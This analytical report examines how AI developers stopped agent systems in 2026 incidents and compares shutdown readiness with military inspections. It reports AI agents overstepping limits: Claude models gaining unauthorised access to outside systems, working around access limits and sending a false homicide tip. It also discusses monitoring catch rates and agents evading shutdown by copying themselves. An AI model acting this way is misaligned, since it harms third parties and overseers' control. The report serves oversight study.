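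On 29 July, staff found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. They had probably missed it because it had little traffic, so it appeared in few logs and there were few users to ask about it.

This is the clearest readiness gap in the public record of AI shutdowns. For up to six days, a manager relying on the report of 23 July would have wrongly believed that the whole family was off. Nothing suggests that whoever wrote the report was dishonest, and OpenAI published the correction itself. The mistake was in how the shutdown was confirmed. Checking that every known copy has stopped is fairly easy, but it does not reveal a copy missing from the list. To find those, someone has to search the machines for anything running the family's weights, without starting from a list of jobs.

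OpenAI's tools may have made the search harder. At the end of August, the company was still developing a way to identify and halt evaluations across the company by job type, agent type or task. It described this tool as a way to stop evaluations "quickly and conclusively", which the July responders had not been able to do for the model family. It was also working on a system to end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond.

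The two-week pause in training that OpenAI reported in August was a separate decision, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls it narrower than the word "pause" implies. It applied to models that OpenAI intended to release, so it did not include the research model behind the break-in. The pause is therefore not evidence that OpenAI can shut down a dangerous model.

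### Anthropic's slow discoveries

Anthropic's other incidents of 2026 show that a developer may not learn for months that there was something to stop. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. It had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this one about seven months after it happened, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts that the company noticed only in August, while preparing material for METR.

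Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes the count of four much more reliable than the earlier count of three, although it depends on the initial scan catching the right transcripts and on Claude judging other Claude models correctly.

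Anthropic disclosed less serious cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or worked around limits on what they could reach. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

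On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer.

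The police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though Anthropic's notice came 81 days after the tip, closer to three months. Anthropic found the October cases in a review that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The date it found this one is not public, so we don't know how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how much passed between then and telling the police.

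Even a perfect stop command would not have helped with the false tip. The model did the damage with a single form submission and had finished by the time anyone read the transcript. For short tasks like this, monitoring has to catch the action before it happens, or a person has to approve it.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". One advantage over stopping individual runs is that the company doesn't need to know which run is misbehaving. Anthropic also set a condition for resuming, although it decides for itself when that condition is met. The suspension covers evaluations, but the October report also concerned the use of Claude inside the company, and agents that staff use for ordinary work may still have internet access.

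The suspension also needs checking, because in all four earlier incidents Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A developer that has made this mistake before should test the connection from inside the evaluations rather than rely on the setting meant to block it.

### The times side by side

OpenAI's July response appears twice in this table because stopping one evaluation and stopping the whole model family took very different lengths of time.

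| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts off customers, June | People outside the company; date not public | Government order arrived at 5:21 pm ET on 12 June | Late that evening, at most about 7 hours later | Press reports within about 24 hours for customers; nothing public on cloud copies or internal use |
| OpenAI alert, 27 June | 27 June, after related signs in late May | On-call staff let the run continue | No stop | None |
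| OpenAI service crash, July | 5 July | 5 July | Service offline on 5 July; evaluations resumed on 7 July | Agents back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July |
| OpenAI stops one evaluation, July | 12:03 UTC on 19 July | Time not public | Began at 17:37 UTC; new launches blocked by 20 July | No public time for the end of the last run |
| OpenAI stops the model family, July | 19 July | Date not public | Reported complete by 23 July | Another checkpoint found and shut down on 29 July |
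| Anthropic responds to the false tip and similar cases | For the tip, between 18 July and 7 October | By 9 October | Live internet off for internal evaluations by 9 October | No public test that it is off |

Anthropic's seven hours and OpenAI's 5 hours and 34 minutes measure different intervals, so they don't show that OpenAI is faster. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit on the time from an order to a completed cut-off, while OpenAI's is the time from an alert to the beginning of a stop. Measured from the same alert to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint, OpenAI's time would be ten days. Outsiders can't calculate Anthropic's time from the first report of the jailbreak.

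In OpenAI's case, noticing the behaviour and deciding to stop it took the most time. Staff first saw this kind of behaviour in late May, nearly eight weeks before responders began stopping runs on 19 July, and 22 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the one that led to a stop. The 5 hours and 34 minutes are a tiny part of that time. A developer that advertises how quickly its stop command works may be giving an accurate figure for the step that adds least to the total delay.

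The other weak point was confirming that nothing had been missed. OpenAI missed a checkpoint when it reported the model family shut down, and Anthropic missed a set of transcripts when it first counted its incidents. The two counts served different purposes, and Anthropic's error left no model running. But in both cases, careful people with full access to their company's systems wrongly believed they had covered everything. A customer told that a developer has stopped "all" copies has good reason to ask how the developer knows its list of copies is complete.

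### How far these few cases go

OpenAI's missed checkpoint disproves the claim that a leading developer can always tell at once whether it has shut down a model, but it does not show how often such mistakes happen. OpenAI's shutdown of the model family is the only stop here whose confirmation outsiders can check against later events, and that confirmation was wrong. With one failure in one attempt, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 2.5 per cent to 100 per cent.

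Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the case was a random sample of shutdowns. Outsiders know about OpenAI's case because agents attacked another company, which had already disclosed the attack. Most stops that go well would leave no public trace. Anthropic's February rollback, for instance, stayed private for six months. The known cases therefore probably make developers look worse at stopping their systems than they usually are. Some failed stops may also have gone unnoticed, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

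The companies also wrote most of the record themselves. OpenAI had reasons to protect its reputation, but a false timeline could have caused it serious trouble. It had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, and Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office had sent it a subpoena that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Ranking the two companies on these records would be unfair because OpenAI disclosed more detail. Its hour-by-hour timeline shows a five-hour delay and a missed checkpoint. Anthropic published the minute the government's letter arrived but not the minute access ended, so readers cannot check its June stop for similar faults. If customers punish the company that gives more detail, the next company to have an incident will give less. Omitting a time should count against a shutdown claim at least as much as reporting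 a long delay.

None of these stops involved a model that was trying to stay on. OpenAI's agents gained wide access to its systems, but they were trying to solve the tasks in the evaluation, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. The July responders faced agents that mostly ignored them. Agents with the same access that set out to avoid a shutdown could have copied themselves elsewhere or used the monitoring credentials against the people looking for them. The time it took to stop these agents is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to stop agents that resisted.

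## Judging how far the military record applies to AI

The stops of 2026 are too few to show how often shutdown claims fail. Armed forces have a much longer record of readiness reports, but it covers soldiers, ships and vehicles. How well it applies to AI companies depends on why the military reports were wrong. The record would be a poor guide if the cause was specific to armies, such as their promotion system, but if people in most jobs overrate their own readiness, AI companies probably do too.

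### Self-assessment outside the armed forces

Every year, governments must score their own ability to handle health emergencies for the World Health Organization (WHO). They can also invite a team of domestic and independent experts to score it. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries that had done both in the same year. On a scale of 0 to 100, the governments' own scores were 13 points higher on average. The difference was about 11 points among both the richest and the poorest countries, so poverty doesn't explain it.

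The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 points in 2022–23, as the WHO revised both questionnaires and brought their definitions closer together. Some of the early gap therefore probably came from mismatched questions, much as Marine squadrons read "present state" in different ways. Different countries invited experts in each period, which may also have affected the trend. Closer agreement between the two sets of scores also doesn't show that either is accurate. Bishowkarma and colleagues note that earlier studies found no clear link between either set and how countries fared against COVID-19.

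Hospital staff overrate themselves too. *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?* surveyed doctors and nurses in surgical clinics at six German hospitals. They reported cleaning their hands more than 80 per cent of the time on almost every type of occasion that requires it. Observers on ward rounds mostly saw rates of 70 per cent or less. The gap was largest just before sterile tasks, at 62 percentage points for doctors and 37 for nurses.

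The staff generally overestimated their hand cleaning most where they did it least. This is partly arithmetic, because someone who rarely does a task has more room to overstate how often they do it than someone who nearly always does it. When the researchers allowed for this, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

The German staff were answering a survey, not reporting to a commander, so inflated reporting can happen without a military chain of command. But both examples come from health care, and neither shows how large the gap would be in a software company.

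### Five predictions

If the military pattern carries over to AI, five things should be true of AI companies. The table lists each one with a result that would count against it. The cut-offs are rough judgements, but setting them before anyone runs the tests makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

| Prediction | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies' ratings of their own shutdown readiness cluster near "ready" | Of 30 companies using the same four-level scale, fewer than half choose the top two levels |
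| Parts of a shutdown path pass tests that the whole path fails | Of 20 companies whose parts have all passed separately, at least 18 stop everything at the first full attempt |
| Stops used every day work better than stops never used | Over a year of real incidents, rarely used stops succeed as often as everyday stops of similar size |
| Gaps are widest where systems change fastest and outsiders see least | Surprise tests find as many faults in slow-changing public products as in fast-changing internal systems |
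| Readiness looks best just before a review | Companies tested without notice do as well as companies given a month's notice, when a lottery decides which is which |

Companies' reports may cluster near "ready", because a company that admits it would be slow to stop its model has little to gain if all its competitors claim to be ready. However, the best evidence so far is a poll by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, in which many people admitted gaps in their knowledge. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56 per cent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down or overriding it.

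These people were answering a poll and had no customer to reassure, so their answers are more like what the officers told auditors than what those officers signed in their reports. Some of the answers still look optimistic. In a preview by ISACA, 32 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour, and 7 per cent expected to need longer. But according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12 per cent had a documented process that their organisation tested regularly. So at least 20 per cent believed they could halt a system within an hour but had no such process.

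Developers' public statements are harder to compare, because no two use the same scale. Outside grades that cover only documents don't solve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the chip company NVIDIA 75 per cent for its incident procedures. It quoted a passage on the benefits of regular safety drills, but the passage gives no date or result for any drill. The grade is fair for a written framework, but a customer could easily mistake it for a grade for performance.

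Self-ratings may also depend on whether admitting a weakness helps or hurts the rater. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* lists the scores that 127 governments gave themselves in 2016. On several capacities, including legislation and chemical emergencies, at least one government gave itself zero. A low score can help a health ministry argue for money. An AI company's security team might be equally frank when it asks for a larger budget, while its sales team might be much less frank.

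Different teams may build the alert, the stop command and the count of running copies, and each can test its own part without testing whether the parts work together. An outage at Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows how this can go wrong. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch several times before, and they followed the written procedure. The switch correctly skipped the rule that ran the tool, but another piece of code then tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and crashed.

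Websites accounting for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The fault had been in the code for years, and a test that checked only whether the switch skipped the rule would have missed it. OpenAI's July shutdown went wrong at a similar point, when staff stopped the jobs they knew about and the confirmation step missed a checkpoint. Neither case shows how common such failures are.

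Using a stop regularly exposes faults while they are still easy to fix, and keeps staff in practice. Cloudflare's outage is useful evidence here too, because the company, the switch and the procedure were the same as in earlier successes, but nobody had ever applied the switch to that type of rule.

AI companies get regular practice at milder stops. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that they have restricted access to models during fairly minor incidents. Anthropic cut off its customers quickly in June 2026, while OpenAI had trouble stopping a whole model family in July. This fits the prediction, but everyday stops also tend to be easier. A fair test would compare stops of similar size.

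Any change can break a shutdown path, so fast change creates more chances for one to break. When outsiders see little of a system, fewer people can notice the problem. OpenAI's missed checkpoint and Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations both involved internal work. But internal research systems usually change quickly and are also hidden from outsiders, so these cases cannot show whether fast change or limited scrutiny matters more.

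A study of American nursing homes offers some evidence on whether scrutiny alone helps. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* found that after Hurricane Ian, residents were more likely to be hospitalized, but not more likely to die, if their home's safety inspection had lapsed. Among inspected homes, compliance with the standards made no detectable difference. Perhaps staff who expect an inspector stay better prepared. But homes with lapsed inspections may have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that inspections prevented hospitalizations.

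**Preparing for the inspector.** No scheduled outside review of an AI shutdown path is on public record, so the evidence on this prediction has to come from other industries. In Finland, food producers got the top grade in 50.6 per cent of announced inspections and 37.8 per cent of unannounced ones, according to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*. Some of the largest differences were in displaying the last inspection report, keeping storage areas clean and wearing proper work clothes, all of which staff can fix in a day. Dairies did slightly better when the visit was unannounced. Inspectors may also have made more unannounced visits where they expected trouble, which would exaggerate the overall difference.

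*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital through an accreditation survey, a visit by outside assessors. The hospital's performance rose steeply before the survey and dropped straight afterwards. The same quality manager was in charge throughout, so a change of manager cannot explain the drop. But a Danish trial found that unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems in hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. Australia still made short-notice assessments compulsory for its hospitals after its own trial in 2017.

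Perhaps these results differ because advance notice helps people hide only the problems they can fix quickly. If so, a month's warning would let an AI developer update its list of running copies and put its best engineer on call, but might not be enough to repair a badly designed stop command.

### Why AI companies might do better than armies

A realistic test of an army brigade takes weeks of soldiers' time and wears out vehicles, but an AI developer can run an automatic test every night that starts a copy of a model on test servers, stops it and checks the result. In the earlier example of a company making 20 relevant changes a week, testing every four weeks left the shutdown path broken 31 per cent of the time. By the same hidden-fault formula, nightly tests would cut this to about 1.4 per cent, provided that they find every fault and staff repair each one immediately.

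Software companies also switch off faulty software and roll back changes as part of ordinary work, which gives them more practice with real emergencies than most army units get. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had a "red button" to disable the faulty part ready about 25 minutes after the outage began, and had finished rolling it out within 40 minutes, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. At Cloudflare, automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after a faulty change, and traffic recovered about a minute after they began reversing it.

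Deployers can even buy tools for stopping AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials that agents need.

Another advantage is that a server can log the second at which a program ended, whereas a mission rating may rest on a commander's opinion. Software companies also sometimes publish detailed accounts of their failures. Cloudflare published one, including the faulty lines of code, on the day of its outage.

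Finally, there are few leading developers. METR's comparison covered twelve companies with published safety policies, while the quarterly readiness reports to Congress had to cover more than 9,000 military units. A small team of inspectors could visit all twelve companies each month and would not need several layers of summaries, which tend to omit bad news.

These are good reasons to think that AI companies could close the readiness gap more easily than armies can, but there is less evidence that they have done so. Only 12 per cent of ISACA's respondents reported a regularly tested shutdown process, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still listed incident procedures validated through exercises as work to be done. The tests that are easiest to run also often cover the least. A nightly test on spare servers, for example, leaves out the cloud partner and the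 vice-president who has to approve the stop.

Tests that run the same way each time can miss a fault no matter how often they are repeated. Google took the standard precaution of releasing the code behind its outage one region at a time. But the part that failed never ran during the release, because only a later policy change could trigger it, according to a Google report quoted by Willison (2025).

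Logs have limits too. Medical records do not always reveal differences in how well doctors perform, so Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent people posing as patients to medical practices in New Jersey. A server log is harder to embellish than a doctor's notes, but both omit anything that nobody recorded.

People also decide how to summarise the logs, so the same objective records can produce different figures. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial and 20 in none. Axios reports that it caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour, which fits these results only if an attack counts as caught when the monitoring spotted it at least once in ten trials. The share caught in every trial, 20 per cent, is the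 better figure for someone who wants to know how many attacks the monitoring would reliably catch.

The small number of AI developers makes them easier to watch, but it does not help with watching the thousands of businesses that run agents on their models.

### Why AI might be harder

Stopping every copy of a popular model for a realistic shutdown drill means turning away paying customers, some of whom may switch to a competitor and stay there. An army does not face this commercial risk when it runs an exercise. The developer can reduce the lost business by moving customers to an older model during the drill, but it still has a strong reason to test on spare servers and put off the full test.

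An army also generally knows where its tanks are, whereas a developer whose weights have leaked may not know how many copies exist, and it cannot shut down what others build on them, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. The profile's examples of emergency procedures for large training runs include keeping the work in specific data centres and setting up a direct line to the cloud operator, who can cut off the hardware on request. These measures would make a developer's own runs easier to stop, but they would not help it shut down a stolen copy.

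Chips that run only with a valid licence might stop such copies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed them in 2024. Versions of the technology exist, but according to Axios the centre says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to use the mechanism.

Secrecy is a further problem. Congress gets regular, if vague, reports on military readiness, but outsiders may not know that an internal AI model exists. Several companies have agreed to show American authorities new models before release, though DW notes that the agreement is voluntary and would not stop a product still in testing. Access may improve. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's,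 and Perez reports that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. That access would help check shutdown claims only if the evaluators may watch a shutdown and publish the result.

An AI system may also not cooperate with its own shutdown. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the July incident offers no assurance of control over more capable systems.

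The military record is therefore a better guide to how AI companies will report their readiness than to how their systems will fail. Unclear definitions, optimism and the wish to look good appear in organisations that have little else in common. Failure rates do not carry over in the same way. For instance, the share of expired certifications in the Navy's Japan-based fleet can't be used to estimate how many AI shutdown paths are broken.

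### Dangers of a working switch

Some critics worry more about the harm a working shutdown switch could do than about the switch failing. It could stop a system by mistake, give a saboteur a target or help a government punish a company it dislikes.

Cloudflare's outage shows how a false stop can spread. Engineers meant to turn off a tool that no customer used, and the system that delivered the change sent it to every server within seconds. Cloudflare normally releases software gradually to catch mistakes early. It had planned similar protection for this system after another outage in November but had not finished it. An emergency stop needs the same speed that made this mistake so damaging. Rehearsing the stop on a small part of the network first would expose many faults without slowing it in an emergency.

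The less it costs to stop an AI system, the more readily a company should do it. Suppose that stopping costs *C*, that it prevents a loss *L* if the alert is real, and that the alert has probability *p* of being real. Stopping is worth it on average when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If a stop costs $1 million and would prevent a $500 million disaster, the company should stop whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.2 per cent. If hospitals and power companies depend on the model and a stop costs $50 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Anything that makes stopping cheaper, such as a backup system or a way to halt only one group of agents, lets the company act on weaker evidence.

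People can also fail to use a working stop. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A company that makes its staff too afraid of stopping a system unnecessarily would make this kind of failure more likely.

CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a compulsory kill switch would give saboteurs a weakness to exploit in systems on which banks, power grids and water suppliers are coming to depend. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to guarantee the government access. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in the chip. In the Washington Examiner's *An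 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen also warn of new risks to infrastructure, and prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

The comparison with the chip is imperfect, as CyberScoop's article partly concedes. The chip exposed private messages, while a kill switch could make a service unavailable. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would keep control of the switch, and the government would have to order the company to use it. Developers can already turn off their own services, so an intruder with the right access could do so today. Still, a switch that stops everything with one command makes stolen credentials more valuable. Requiring two people to approve a stop would reduce that danger, but both would have to be reachable, even at night or on a weekend.

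A model's willingness to stop can become a weakness. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that, without a way to check who had sent a stop request, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with unauthorised ones. A test of an AI stop should therefore include requests that the system ought to refuse. Both opinion pieces call for more testing in general, and tests of this kind could show whether the switch itself is a weak point.

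Political misuse is a realistic worry. According to Perez, the government never published its June order to Anthropic or stated its legal basis. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent rules for using it, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that, in a separate dispute, a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

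Lieu draws the opposite conclusion from the June order. Because the law had no risk thresholds or "graduated options", the government had to improvise with a trade rule, and Lieu argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks rejecting the bill would leave the government without a switch, but a weaker defence of any particular bill. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

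CyberScoop's article adds that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if Washington can have them switched off. The June order had already given them reason to do so, without any new law. A foreign hospital can best protect itself with a backup that does not depend on the same developer. Such a backup would also reduce the harm from a justified shutdown.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a much larger switch, made up of the technology, laws and institutions countries would need to halt dangerous AI development together. They argue that it would be valuable even to people who doubt AI will escape human control, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats. But an international switch would raise the same questions about misuse on a larger scale, and governments could disagree about when to use it.

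A developer can test its own shutdown path without giving any government new powers, so most of these objections apply to legal mandates more than to testing. Testing still has political implications, because a company that can cut off its customers within an evening can obey an unjustified order as quickly as a justified one.

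## Which military inspections narrowed the gap

Auditors can expose an inflated report by comparing documents, but learning what a unit can do requires testing it. Armed forces have run such tests for decades. The tests differ in who inspects, how much notice the unit gets, whether it performs its whole task, what happens if it fails, and whether anything improves afterwards. An inspection can find the same gap every two years without narrowing it, because narrowing it takes repairs, training and time that inspectors don't provide.

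### NATO's tactical evaluations

NATO uses tactical evaluations to measure its members' air units against the alliance's standards, as the Portuguese Air Force's *NATO Evaluation* explains. The inspectors come from several countries, so they have less reason than a unit's own superiors to protect its commander. Stars and Stripes' *NATO team tests Aviano's response to mock attack* describes 100 inspectors from 11 countries watching an American base in Italy respond to simulated attacks.

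In these inspections, a unit performs a large part of its wartime task. During one evaluation, the American fighter wing at Spangdahlem in Germany marked off part of its own base and treated it as the airfield it had deployed to. It had to repair aircraft there, send them on combat sorties and guard against mock terrorists. An American inspection had already covered the packing and departure, according to Spangdahlem Air Base's *Wing undergoes two major inspections*. But nobody had to keep the wing supplied on a distant airfield for a month, as they might in a war.

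The amount of notice varies from none to many months. On 25 August 2021, a NATO team tested Italian F-35s in Estonia without warning and confirmed that they could guard Baltic airspace, according to MilitaryLeak's *Evaluation Team Confirm Italian Air Force F-35 Detachment* (2021). The evaluation of Belgium's F-16s began in early 2019 and finished in March 2021, partly because of the pandemic, according to MilitaryLeak's *Belgian Air Component F-16 Fighters Ready for NATO Response Force* (2021). The wing at Spangdahlem held six months of exercises before a 55-hour evaluation, King and Thomas write in *NATO OPEVAL Sabers soar*. The base in Italy also prepared for months, and its chief of inspection told Stars and Stripes, "We're not going to not do well."

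Six months of exercises is training, so this preparation probably narrows the gap for a while. But the grade then reflects the wing at its best, and an enemy might attack in an ordinary week. The test in Estonia avoided this problem, although the Italians had already been doing the same job there for three months. Published accounts of tactical evaluations mostly report that a unit has passed. Without failure rates, or results for the same units over several years, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations made units more ready.

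### The Army's combat training centres

The U.S. Army's combat training centres imitate war much more closely. GAO's *Army Training* (1991) describes the National Training Center in California, where visiting units fought for up to two weeks against a resident opposing force of 2,800 soldiers. The opposing force used Soviet tactics and drove vehicles that looked Soviet. Lasers registered hits, staff recorded the radio traffic and filmed the battles, and experienced observers followed the visiting units.

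GAO compared seven battalions' readiness reports with their results at a training centre, and all seven performed worse than they had reported. Five had rated their training C-1, which at the time meant they needed no more than 14 days of extra training to master all their essential tasks. After a 14-day exercise, these five still had not mastered many of those tasks. One artillery battalion had rated itself fully trained in supporting other troops with its guns but could not do so effectively at the centre. A light infantry battalion that had rated itself fully trained in air assault attacked the wrong place and suffered casualties from friendly fire.

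The battalions had done better at home because the tests there were easier. One infantry unit marked an area of chemical contamination with warning cards on the ground and in the trees, then held the exercise at night, when nobody could see the cards. Several exercises stopped for the weekend. Officers at several units told GAO that evaluators left serious weaknesses out of their formal reports to avoid harming the commander's career, and mentioned them informally instead.

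GAO chose the battalions by judgement, so the result of seven out of seven does not give a failure rate for the whole Army. But officials throughout the Army told the auditors that units generally did better at home. Some at the Army's training command thought the centres were too hard because units faced a stronger enemy there than any they would meet in war. If they were right, a battalion could lose at the centre and still be ready to fight, and the true gap was smaller than these results suggest.

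The centres were better at finding the gap than at closing it. Four of the seven battalions did little or no unit training in the three months after their visit, and one of these soon transferred nearly 60 per cent of the soldiers in its key leadership posts. Only two battalions reported a lower training rating after the visit than before it. GAO wanted the Army to use results from the centres as the starting point for later readiness reports, but the Department of Defense objected that units visited the centres too rarely for this.

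In 1999, GAO found that many units were arriving at the training centres unprepared. Of the 96 battalion commanders who answered its survey, 47 per cent said their unit had been only somewhat or marginally ready for battalion-level tasks. The centres responded by making the exercises easier, for example by restricting mines, artillery and chemical weapons. At the National Training Center, an average of 15 per cent of tank and fighting vehicle crews missed the training because their vehicles had broken down.

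Easier exercises also make it hard to compare results over time, because a battalion that did as well in 1998 as another had in 1990 might have been much weaker. The Army was spending about $1 billion a year on this training but had never standardised the data it collected, so it did not know how much units were improving. GAO's *Impact of the Army's National Training Center* (1984) predicted that units would benefit in the long term as more soldiers repeated the training, but fifteen years later nobody could check this. GAO reported that 80 per cent of the commanders who responded to the 1999 survey found the exercises useful for improving their units' proficiency, which may well have been right but was another self-assessment.

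### Fighter pilots over Vietnam

The best evidence that training against realistic opponents improves performance comes from the air war over North Vietnam. The U.S. Navy and Air Force flew versions of the same fighter, the F-4, against the same enemy, but only the Navy changed its training in time to affect the results. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that Navy pilots shot down nine MiG fighters and lost six aircraft from October 1967 to October 1968. The Air Force shot down 27 and lost 24 between October 1967 and March 1968.

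The United States then stopped bombing the North, and the Navy used the pause to set up a school called Top Gun. Combat veterans taught crews to fight against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972, more than 200 naval aviators had attended and returned to the fleet. The Air Force considered changing its own training but thought it could not spare the aircraft and people. After the bombing resumed in 1972, Navy F-4 squadrons shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, a ratio of 2 to 1.

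The exact ratios mean little, since two more losses would have halved the Navy's ratio to 6 to 1. The services also differed in more than training. The Navy's newest heat-seeking missile scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's scored four in 31 attempts. Navy crews returned for several tours, but under Air Force policy, less experienced pilots kept replacing experienced ones. Even so, Air Force crews interviewed after the war named the Navy's training as the most important reason for its success, and they had no obvious motive to flatter a rival service.

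Top Gun was a school, so it provides evidence about realistic training and only indirectly about inspections. It was based on the idea that most losses come in a fighter's first few engagements, and that realistic exercises could let people make those early mistakes in peacetime. According to the think tank CSBA, the Army's National Training Center and the Air Force's Red Flag exercises were based on the same idea.

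The missiles also show how an unrealistic test can mislead. Before the war, tests predicted that the radar-guided Sparrow would hit 71 per cent of the time. From 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows and got about 27 kills, a rate of less than 9 per cent. Angevine explains that nearly all the tests had used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and that testers blamed any failure on poor maintenance or a badly run test.

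### The Navy's move to shorter notice

The Board of Inspection and Survey (INSURV) examines the physical condition of the U.S. Navy's ships. Inspectors check equipment throughout a ship, and the board combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. INSURV calls the inspection an "open-book test" because crews can read the standards beforehand. The board doesn't test whether a crew can fight. It can recommend that the Navy retire a ship, and the law requires it to report the fleet's condition to Congress in a form the public can read.

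For years, US Navy crews knew the date of an inspection well in advance. They borrowed parts from other ships and made temporary repairs, according to Navy Times' *The US Navy's aging surface fleet struggles to keep ships up* (2020). A Navy spokesperson admitted that the consistently good inspection scores had not accurately reflected the ships' condition. In 2019 the Navy began inspecting with little notice, and ships could no longer postpone an inspection because something had just broken. Congress required minimal notice by law from 1 January 2020.

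The Navy also shortened the interval between inspections to three years, down from six for surface ships. On 1 October 2019, 180 of the fleet's 356 vessels were overdue by the new standard, according to the U.S. Navy's *Annual INSURV Report 2020* (2020). Inspecting 356 vessels every three years takes about 119 inspections a year. In fiscal year 2019, the Navy completed 60 inspections of ships in service, even though its inspection board was more than twice as busy as usual. The next year's report covered 55 inspections, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Surface Fleet Surveys Indicate Decline in Readiness*. At that pace, many ships would have no recent inspection result.

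Surface ships' scores for propulsion and for electrical systems each fell by 20 per cent between 2014 and 2019. The Navy attributed the drop to the shorter notice ships got before inspections. Bryan Clark, the retired submariner who had criticised the fleet's training waivers, told Navy Times that this probably explained part of the drop, but that ships were also getting too little time for maintenance. The dates support Clark, because some scores had been slipping for years and the Navy removed the option of a waiver only in July 2019, less than three months before the end of the fiscal year.

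Clark also saw a use for the old warning period. Before an announced inspection, crews switched on equipment they hardly ever used, found faults and repaired them. Short notice gives the board a more accurate picture of the ship, but these repairs then happen only if crews make such checks all year round. The Navy did order more of these checks, including regular runs at full power.

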